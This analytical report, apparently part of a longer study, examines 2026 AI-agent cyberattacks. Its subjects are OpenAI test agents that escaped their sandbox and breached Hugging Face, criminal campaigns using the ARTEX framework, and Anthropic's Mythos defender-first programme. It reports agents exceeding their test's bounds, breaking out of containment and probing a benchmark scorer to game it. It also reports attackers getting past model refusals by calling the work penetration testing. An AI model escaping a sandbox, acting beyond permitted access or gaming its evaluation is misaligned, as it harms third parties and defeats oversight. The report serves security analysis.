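The agents took over much of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure in hours, but the whole attack took days. They took 18 hours to gain administrative access, which is not obviously faster than human attackers. The Twitter attackers, who had no AI agents, needed about 24 hours to get from their phishing calls to the account takeovers. The agents' breakout was slow compared with CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes for criminals. It took nearly two hours even when measured from the first command instead of the first secret credentials.

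The access-to-goal time depends on what the agents' goal was. OpenAI describes them as looking for the answers to their tasks, which would make the private benchmark file a reasonable end point. But Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the code that proves a task complete, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the file was only a clue, and there is no clear moment at which the agents reached their goal.

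The agents spent about two-thirds of the total attack time getting online, setting up a base and looking for a way in, before they had access to anything at Hugging Face. A criminal group using the same agents could skip part of this because it would start with an internet connection and a chosen target. The agents took 37 hours to go from finding the 14 users' credentials to gaining administrative access.

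The agents spent very little of the attack waiting for a victim to act. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and the first secret credentials came back three minutes after an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. If the agents were working for all 4.7 days, agents 4.7 times as fast would have finished within a day. They would probably have taken longer, because many of the agents came from test batches that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11, and a faster model would not have made those launches happen earlier.

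### 17,600 actions, most of them useless

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and July 13. On the busiest day, July 11, they took 7,677, or more than five a minute. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the blogger skybrian quotes the company's assessment that most actions "went nowhere" but that the agents tried enough approaches to find a route through several systems.

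Someone who tried one action a minute for eight hours a day would need 37 working days to try as many. A human expert would skip many of the dead ends, so this is not an estimate of how long a person would have taken. Their numbers let the agents try unlikely ideas, and when one sandbox expired, they rebuilt their tools in another and carried on.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agents behaved somewhat cautiously and were mapping out what they could do, not trying to break things.

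### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. noze reports that with one of these credentials, the agents could reach 181 devices on the private network. The agents read an internal database but did not change it, and network records rule out a bulk copy.

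The only customer content the agents opened was in five datasets. Hugging Face first described these as solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related benchmark. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company later weakened this claim. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the corrected version, in which the company says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection.

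Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets and apps on its site, and its published software packages were clean. This is the most important limit on the harm, because it means the intrusion did not become a supply-chain attack on the site's users.

The agents had the permissions to try something similar with Hugging Face's own software. On July 13, they used a stolen key to change a private code repository and propose an edit, which triggered the company's automatic tests. The proposal was closed without reaching any product. By the definitions used here, the agents compromised a hosted service but not a distribution channel.

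### Detection and containment

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security signals and pick out the serious ones, and credits this system with detecting the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system connected the signals but failed to alert the team on call. The agents did most of their damage over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

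The agents had Hugging Face's credentials for more than eleven hours before they ran their first command on its servers. If the company had revoked those credentials and closed the flaw by midday on Saturday, it might have stopped the attack without having to rebuild any servers.

On Monday Hugging Face cut the agents' access. In the cleanup, it closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also recovered some of the agents' logs from their outside base, which is why its reconstruction is so detailed.

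The number of recorded actions fell by half on Sunday, before the company cut access. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early that day, but they do not know why. Hugging Face contained the attack after many agents had already stopped, so we don't know how it would have coped if all 700 had continued.

### Nine days to identify the attacker

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it knew an AI agent system was responsible but did not know whose it was. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

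OpenAI found the connection only because its agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Its monitoring tool flagged this attack on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Both companies then realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made the connection public on July 21.

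OpenAI took far longer to notice the attack than the agents took to carry it out. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The team could then have prevented the breach if it had stopped the test this time.

Schneier, a security expert, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under American computer crime law. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and was also an experiment that escaped the lab. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

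### Why commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face's responders first tried to use leading commercial models to find out what the agents had done. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

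The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. They used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which by their estimate took hours instead of days.

The refusals did not affect the initial detection, which relied on Hugging Face's own system, and the company does not say how long they delayed the response. Even a short delay could have mattered, because the responders had to know which credentials the agents had taken before they could be sure of replacing them all. The agents had encoded much of what they stole. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, noze reports, and the responders used GLM-5.2 to help decode the rest. The logs were also full of misleading material, including agents' monologues and harmless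 benchmark code that looked like malware, according to SANS, a security training organization.

Hugging Face does not think hosted models should drop their safeguards. If a provider accepted attack code from anyone who claimed to be investigating an incident, attackers would make the same claim. Providers can instead vet defenders in advance, and SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have programs that give selected users access to their most capable cybersecurity models. SANS warns against relying on an exception process in an emergency and recommends having a tested model ready. That advice seems right for a company of Hugging Face's size, but a smaller one may lack the hardware or staff to run such a model and would depend more on getting approval beforehand.

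### A new capability or ordinary weaknesses?

OpenAI calls the agents' skills "a critical shift in the security landscape". It stresses that they found unknown flaws, shared what they learned and combined small weaknesses into a complete attack without human direction. Security researcher Thomas Ptacek is more skeptical. He thinks these were ordinary weaknesses that an older model with good tooling could have exploited.

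There is good evidence that the weaknesses at Hugging Face were ordinary. They included credentials that stayed valid for too long and permissions that were too broad. The agents' biggest gain, administrative access to several clusters, came from one account that someone had given too much power by mistake. Hugging Face says a capable human attacker could have found and exploited these weaknesses. Its admission is more credible than OpenAI's praise for the agents, because Hugging Face would look better if it had lost to an unstoppable attacker, while OpenAI's praise also advertises its own models.

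The escape from OpenAI's test environment is harder to explain this way. The agents used several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product there, and found another way out soon after OpenAI closed the first. In a July 28 post, the programmer Simon Willison notes that the product's developer credited OpenAI staff with reporting eight separate flaws. Willison (2026) concludes that the best models, without safeguards, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found." One successful attack can't establish that, especially since OpenAI's report mentions various other attempts that failed.

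An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a less specialized model, repeated the exploit that had let other agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers, but Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempts to go further. It may have learned the exploit from the agents' shared messages. This suggests that a weaker model can repeat an exploit once a stronger one has found it, but not that it would have found the exploit alone.

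Ptacek's point about tooling matters because anyone can run hundreds of copies of an older model too. But running more copies helps only if each has some chance of completing every necessary step. Researchers could settle the question by rebuilding Hugging Face's systems as they were on July 11, giving an older model the same tools and number of agents, and seeing how far it gets. Without such a result, on the present evidence, I think the break-in at Hugging Face probably did not require the newest model, but the escape that preceded it may have.

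Either way, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, so the attack does not show what an ordinary customer could do with them. OpenAI says its usual classifiers would have flagged the high-risk work. In its preliminary experiments, the models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the instructions and tools of its commercial products. Those experiments measured how often a model misbehaves on its own, but a customer who wants to break into something would try much harder to make it attack.

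## Criminal intrusions run with AI agents in 2026

Criminals and spies were using AI agents to break into organizations in the same summer that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not intended. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely quoted case, the extortion of an unnamed company. The intrusion took less than 10 hours. Unit 42, which investigated it, estimates that people would have needed about two weeks.

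### Ten hours in a company's network

The attacker got in through a publicly accessible web service. One agent mapped the company's internal systems, and others searched its code for passwords and access tokens. The tokens gave access to the system that stored the company's most sensitive credentials, including administrative ones. The attacker then stole keys to the company's cloud accounts and used them to run its AI services for further attacks. Unit 42 says the attacker did not need a new zero-day for any of this.

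The attacker failed at one step, planting backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems, because branch protection blocked the change. Branch protection is a code repository setting that prevents changes to important files unless they meet certain conditions, such as a colleague's approval. An agent can write the altered file in seconds but can't approve it on the colleague's behalf. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, notes that this is the only defense known to have held, and that any team could switch it on in an afternoon. Branch protection did not shut the attacker out, because the agents had already set up several other ways to return.

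Unit 42 first called this a ransomware attack. A day later it changed the wording to "ransom attack" and added a note that the incident was an intrusion. The attacker negotiated with the victim, but Cornelißen found no mention of encrypted files in the report. The 10 hours therefore do not include the additional stage of locking the company's systems.

A person directed the agents throughout, setting goals, judging which routes were promising and restarting blocked tasks. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who calls the breach a "human-directed intrusion in which AI orchestrated delegated tactical work."

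During negotiations, the extortionist told Unit 42 that the attack had used AI. Cruz and colleagues also found signs of several AI agents running in parallel, files that passed information between them, and scripts that a model had probably written. Cornelißen's objection that the evidence for AI comes from the extortionist is therefore too harsh. But Cruz and colleagues do not name any of the models, so outsiders can't judge how much the attack depended on the newest ones.

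### Where the two weeks come from

Unit 42 does not explain how it made its estimate. Its report compares the attack to a coordinated effort by several red teams, groups that attack an organization to test its defenses. In a later briefing, covered in News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026), the firm compared 10 hours of AI work to about two weeks of work by a single penetration testing team. The estimate looks like an expert's judgment, since nobody has reported repeating the attack by hand.

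The speed-up depends on how we count the two weeks:

| Two weeks by hand, counted as | Hours | Speed-up if the agents took 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 336 | 33.6 times |
| Ten working days of eight hours | 80 | 8 times |

The lower figure is the better estimate of how much faster the agents worked. The higher one also includes the time gained by working through nights and weekends, which matters to a defender too. The factor of 20 assumed for the SolarWinds, Twitter and npm attacks lies between the two. Neither figure measures the labor saved. If Unit 42 meant a team of four, its two weeks would come to 320 hours of work, compared with at most 10 hours for one person directing the agents.

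A penetration test is also a questionable baseline for a crime. Testers try to find and document as many weaknesses as they can, while a thief needs only one route to something valuable. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 earlier incidents, puts the fastest attackers' time from first access to data theft at 72 minutes. Ten hours is slow by comparison. The 72-minute figure isn't a fair human baseline either, because those attackers may have used AI too and the fastest cases are not typical, but it suggests that two weeks is a long time for a criminal trying to work quickly.

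The September attacker did some of a tester's work. One agent wrote an 80-page report on dozens of weaknesses it had exploited, and Unit 42 matched the intrusion to more than 50 techniques in MITRE's catalogue. But a long list of techniques is weak evidence that an attacker is dangerous. Anthropic writes that another attack stood out because an agent coordinated the techniques, not because there were many of them.

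Unit 42 has made a similar claim about its own testing, saying that three weeks of work with AI models achieved as much as one to two years of penetration testing, which would be 17 to 35 times as fast. The claim came from a briefing on a security service that the company sells, and News Anyway's account doesn't explain how Unit 42 measured it.

Even if the two-week estimate for a human team is right, the agents' benefit to the attacker depends on how quickly the defender detects and removes intruders. At a company that takes 14 days to detect an intruder, the median in Mandiant's investigations, the agents would finish on the first day and a human team at about the time of detection, so both attacks could succeed. At a company that shuts intruders out within a day, only the agents would have enough time.

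### Active minutes and elapsed days

Other reported times from 2026 range from minutes to days, partly because they cover different parts of an attack. ARTEX, listed in the table, is a freely available tool that attackers have used to run AI agents.

| Intrusion | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Marimo server, May | Agent-run intrusion | About 1 hour |
| Mass theft of credentials | Planning, building and running the campaign | Under 6 hours |
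| Web application attack | Agent's active time, spread over two days | 140 minutes |
| Another web application attack | Whole campaign | 12 days |
| Fastest ARTEX attacks | First targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| David Kennedy's account, unverified | Access, data theft and encryption | 14 minutes |

In the Marimo intrusion that Sysdig reported, an AI agent took an hour. A human attacker moved from a Marimo server to a second machine in eight seconds, but had first spent about four hours preparing scripts.

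The credential theft is a better guide to how much preparation AI can save. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who had broken into an organization's cloud systems and used them to attack others. The criminal used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run the campaign in less than six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses and fixed problems as they arose, and the campaign collected thousands of credentials. The six hours include building the tools, which most of the other times leave out, but it is unclear whether they include the original break-in.

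*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) presents Unit 42's study of more than ten campaigns between July and September. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* that a person gained the first access in every campaign and then handed the work to an agent. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when the agent was, a 17-fold difference.

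The speed-up over a whole attack was much smaller. In one campaign, an agent ran about 800 commands in 140 minutes of activity, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. A person entering a command every 23.9 seconds would have needed about 5.3 hours. The agent's activity was spread over two days, so the person could have finished in that time too. This estimate favors the person because it assumes they would use the same commands and never stop for long to think.

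The 12-day campaign involved more than 8,000 commands. At 10.5 seconds each, 8,000 would take about 23 hours, or 8% of the 12 days. If the agent worked at that pace, running the commands instantly would have shortened the campaign by only about a day. Agents in the study did move quickly once they had a goal. In another campaign, an agent used stolen credentials to reach a second server and planted hidden access programs in more than 40 places over 26 minutes.

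David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, described a much faster attack. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* reports his televised claim that more than 30 types of agents attacked one of his customers, stole data and encrypted the company's files within 14 minutes. Staff did not notice for about four and a half hours. Nobody has independently verified the account, and Kennedy did not name the customer. The attackers started with valid usernames and passwords, so the 14 minutes probably leave out the time it took to get them. If the account is accurate, an attack can finish before anyone responds, even if it sets off an alarm in its first minute.

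### From a patch to an attack without a human

In November, Google reported finding an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent, which connected to several AI models. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. Help Net Security quotes Google's conclusion that attackers had automated finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time." The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operator had probably used the system for more than experiments.

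In September, Google wrote that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline. This is compatible with the November statement, because that one concerns activity in the most recent quarter. According to Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), the September report described the most advanced attackers as only beginning to use agents. The six-hour credential theft fits that description, since a person started it with a prompt and a set of instructions.

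Google's November finding is also narrower than some of the coverage suggests. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* says that scripts on the server handled later steps too, such as mapping internal networks. But a person still had to set up the system, and the victims were mainly French media, entertainment and education websites, which suggests that someone had chosen the targets. The operator's own notes called it a "pilot". The published evidence comes from a single server, although Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, which also promotes a Google security product, refers to "bad actors" in the plural.

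The coverage gives no figures for how long exploit_agent took to turn a patch into an attack or how often its exploits worked, so we can't compare its performance with the laboratory tests, in which Mythos Preview took hours.

TechRadar also describes an attack on PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers. Four days after two flaws were disclosed, a campaign hit hundreds of organizations, and the attacker went from first access to administrative control of a network within minutes. The security company GreyNoise tracked the campaign. The attacker probably used AI to build and test exploits and to compile the list of targets. If so, AI could have shortened the four days, but nobody has reported how much of that time the attacker spent working.

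### ARTEX and the FBI's three hours

ARTEX was published in July 2026 as a tool for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. On November 13 the FBI warned that various attackers had been using it since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. That includes the time spent finding a way in, so getting from first access to privileged access took even less time. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that the three-hour figure applies to the fastest cases, not the average.

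Microsoft had published the same three-hour figure in October for attacks by Storm-0940, a group it links to China. The FBI's alert covers one of that group's attacks, so the two warnings may be partly based on the same intrusions.

ARTEX has no AI model of its own. It can use models from Anthropic or OpenAI, but the FBI found that attackers mostly connected it to cheap Chinese models, especially those in DeepSeek's Flash family, which showed few signs of refusing when the attacker described the work as penetration testing. Many attackers therefore use ARTEX without a frontier model. However, iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that one attacker used it with agents from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack three South Korean banks and exposed personal data on about 67,000 people. IBTimes Australia reports that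 the victims lacked basic protections such as a second login step.

ARTEX also lets small groups attack many targets. In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organizations, iAfrica reports. The group had stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. The tool's developer withdrew it on October 8, but copies were already circulating. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet.

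Attackers can also steal the computing power their models need. ITPro reports that a Chinese group ran its own model on compromised cloud machines during attacks on American medical facilities, avoiding one of the main costs of using an open-weight model. Other attackers, as in Unit 42's September case, use a victim's access to hosted models, so their requests reach the developer from a legitimate customer's account.

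### ConnectWise: was it a major platform?

Most of the known victims were not software platforms. The campaigns in Unit 42's November study hit government, logistics, hospitality, manufacturing, agriculture and education. The PaperCut campaign exploited a widely used product, but it compromised customers' copies one at a time without entering the vendor's network. The closest case to a major platform is ConnectWise, whose software helps IT companies manage their customers' computers.

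ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service had permission to enter customers' Microsoft 365 environments, which hold their email and documents. Attackers obtained the service's Microsoft credentials and used them to try to enter more than 2,250 of these environments. This was a supply-chain attack, since it relied on access that customers had already granted. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to Storm-0940, so it was espionage rather than ordinary crime.

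Nobody has published how long the attackers took to compromise ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine lists the company among organizations where the group gained privileged access, "often" in less than three hours. But Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026) notes that ConnectWise has not explained how the attackers first got its credentials. The wider campaign began in September, so the attackers might have had the credentials for hours or for weeks.

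The dates of detection are also uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine reports that ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on October 15 and discovered the unauthorized access on October 17. But according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, Microsoft dates ConnectWise's public advisory to October 16. ConnectWise is unlikely to have announced the access a day before discovering it, so one of the dates is probably wrong, or the October 17 discovery concerned something more specific.

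The attackers moved quickly from ConnectWise to its customers. Microsoft reports 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, enough to try each of 2,250 customers once in about 47 seconds. The same number also appears as the peak rate of the group's separate password-guessing campaign, so it may not be an independent measurement. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers. Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean the attackers saw or copied any data.

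ConnectWise suspended Cloud Backup and took several related services offline to contain the attack. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that the company expected to start reconnecting partners on October 26, ten days after its advisory. The outage therefore lasted much longer than the three hours the group took to gain control of some victims. ConnectWise found no sign that the attackers had compromised its stored backups.

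### How often the agents succeed

IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes a much less successful attacker. In a campaign that Unit 42 reported in July, a Chinese-speaking attacker used an agent running on a DeepSeek model to choose targets, find exploits and launch attacks, but did some of the work manually. The attacker tried more than 460 targets. Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, and those yielded just some basic data. The agent accidentally exposed its own files to the internet, which let Unit 42 read the attacker's instructions.

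The table compares that campaign with three others. CrowdStrike investigated Vapor Panda, another Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX.

| Campaign | Targets | Confirmed successes | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek agent, reported in July | More than 460 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organizations | At least 9 | 4.5% |
| ConnectWise's customers | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | 7% |
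| Storm-0940's password guessing | 327 accounts | 0 | 0% |

These rates are rough because investigators probably missed some successes. The ConnectWise rate is also for an easier task than an ordinary break-in, since the attackers already had credentials that the customers' systems had accepted before. Speed alone did not help with the password guessing. Between October 10 and 14, the campaign made more than 151,000 login attempts, about 460 for each account, and none succeeded.

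The best models did far better in AISI's simulated networks, where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 completed runs. One likely reason is that these models are more capable. The starting point also matters, because AISI's models began inside the network, while a real attacker first has to get in. People provided the first access in every campaign in Unit 42's November study, which suggests that attackers also find agents more useful after the break-in. An agent could therefore fail to break into most organizations and still take over most of the networks it enters.

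Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who will accept any victim. At the July campaign's rate of 3 in 460, an attacker would need about 106 targets for a 50% chance of at least one success, and an agent can work through that many cheaply.

Google says the current tools "trade stealth for velocity". They generate unusual traffic and leave recognizable traces in their code. In more than half of the campaigns in the November study, the agents left notes in their scripts explaining what they were doing and why. The FBI agrees that ARTEX is noisy, but warns that its speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. An alarm is therefore most useful if it automatically cuts off the affected account, as Unit 42 recommends, before anyone has to read it.

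### Which attacks go unreported

Before the ARTEX campaigns of the autumn, Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that AI attacks were still rare and that most of those his company saw were "not very successful". The best-known cases probably overstate how often such attacks succeed, because a company that blocks an agent at the first step has little reason to announce it.

Slow attacks are probably underreported too, because investigators often recognize agents by the speed of their commands. An attacker who told an agent to work at a human pace and leave no notes in its scripts might look like an ordinary intruder. Suppose half of all AI-run intrusions take hours and half take weeks, and investigators recognize AI in 80% of the fast ones but only 20% of the slow ones. Fast intrusions would then make up 80% of the known cases.

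Investigators also learn more about careless attackers. They discovered the July campaign and exploit_agent through servers the attackers had left open to the internet. A more careful group may be slower because it hides its work, or faster because it is more skilled, so we can't tell whether this bias makes the reported times too short or too long. Press coverage adds a bias toward short times. Faisal's headline on the November study gives the 800 commands in 140 minutes, while the article mentions the 12-day campaign in only one sentence.

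## Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders access first

Most attackers who used ARTEX connected it to cheap models that rarely refused requests. A company with a much stronger model can try to keep it from such attackers for a while so that defenders can use it first to fix their software. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that wrote Windows and Chrome exploits within hours in laboratory tests.

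### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. They could use it on their own code and on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

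Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source organizations. The partners at first had to keep their findings confidential, but ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic relaxed this rule in May.

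The case for giving defenders access first is that they search for the same flaws as attackers and can repair those flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and some might release theirs without adequate safeguards.

This works only if the repair reaches a machine in time. Let Tr be the time needed to find, check and report a flaw, Tp the time to write a patch, Ti the time to install it, and H the length of the head start. The machine is safe from that flaw if:

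Tr + Tp + Ti < H

Suppose checking and reporting a flaw take 30 days. Patching a serious flaw takes two weeks on average, according to Anthropic, and installing the patch typically takes about 20 days, according to Sysdig. The total is about 64 days, well within a four-month head start, if someone starts each step as soon as the last one ends. With thousands of flaws, though, most of them have to wait.

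Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out how the company reports the flaws it finds. Anthropic tells the software's maintainers privately and normally makes the flaw public after 90 days, or earlier if a patch comes out. It usually holds back the full technical details for 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the target for a fix is seven days. Anthropic also promises to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of reports.

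While a flaw is still secret, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of the details, a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that Anthropic has not changed its account.

### What the partners and the scans found

By May 22, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Outsiders could not check most of these numbers because the partners had not yet published the flaws.

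Mozilla's result is easier to interpret because the repairs reached users. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. A few months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). The later search found about 12 times as many. Anthropic does not say how much computing each search used, so some of the increase may come from a bigger search.

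Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real flaws. Only 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating, so the model had overstated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws.

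The table follows the open-source findings of all severities from discovery to repair. Most of the May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself, where Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws its models find.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 | Increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
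| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At their average rate over those months, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

Many flaws also remained unpatched after the 90-day deadline. Even if all 629 patches in November fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, 967 of those early reports still had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 were probably false alarms, because Anthropic had sent most of its early reports without an outside check. The patch count also leaves out some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them.

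### Where the repairs got stuck

Checking the findings was the first bottleneck. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through this review process. Part of the gap is harmless, because other people had already reported some of the confirmed flaws and maintainers don't intend to fix others. But Anthropic acknowledges that it and the firms lacked the capacity to report many more.

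Anthropic sent a further 3,225 findings straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. This is faster for Anthropic but leaves the checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looks at the reports that the data-transfer tool curl received from a scanning service Anthropic launched in October. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. That is a 76% error rate among the reports they had assessed, compared with 6% in the firms' reviews. Curl is unusually well checked, so other projects may receive fewer false alarms.

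The second bottleneck was patching. Anthropic reports that several maintainers lacked capacity and that some asked it to slow down. The two-week average for patching a serious flaw is probably too low, since it can include only flaws that someone has already patched.

Companies that repair their own code can work much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that ran on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the open-source rate. The comparison is loose because these flaws may have been easier to fix, but a company can also order its own programmers to fix a flaw instead of having to persuade a volunteer.

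VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, calls the results "a staggering failure" and counts only 217 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats that number. It comes from Anthropic's public list of individual findings, which Anthropic updates only in occasional batches, as VulnCheck itself notes, so the dashboard's total of 629 fixes is the better estimate. That is 12% of the flaws reported to maintainers and less than 2% of everything the models flagged, most of which no maintainer has seen.

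VulnCheck also argues that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it traces to the company. But that is about twice the rate Google found for all flaws disclosed in 2026, and two cases are too few to show whether the rates differ. We would also expect a low rate if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

### An intrusion on the first day

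At least one group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview during the defenders' head start. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who gained access on the day the model was announced and had used it regularly since, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

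The forum was a Discord channel. Fortune (2026) reports that the group got in partly because one member was a third-party contractor, and The Next Web adds that the members apparently guessed the model's web address. The group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Vetting the partners could not have prevented this, because the weak point was a supplier.

Bloomberg published the story on April 21, so the group had access to the model for up to two weeks. The model needed far less time than that to write exploits in the laboratory. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, asks readers to imagine criminals with the same access. They could have done serious damage in that time. But the model stayed on servers that Anthropic or its vendors controlled, so Anthropic could cut off access once it found out.

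Each additional partner increases the chance of a leak. If each organization independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, with 50 organizations. With 200, it is 87%. The 1% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why it is hard to give many defenders early access while keeping outsiders out.

### When attackers can get a comparable model

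A leak matters less once attackers can download a similar model. AISI estimates that two leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If the same lag applies from April 7, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November 2026. By the end of that period, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them.

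The lag may be longer for a whole attack. In July, the best open-weight model AISI had tested still got less far in The Last Ones than Opus 4.6, released in February. That put it at least five months behind Opus 4.6 on this network, and Opus 4.6 was weaker than Mythos Preview.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic again estimated 6 to 12 months, this time for many other companies to have comparable models. That would be between December 2026 and June 2027. GPT-5.5's score on ExploitGym suggests that OpenAI was closer than that. But a rival's hosted model with working safeguards is much less useful to attackers than an open-weight model without them, so the date when rivals have comparable models should be treated separately from the date when comparable open-weight models are available.

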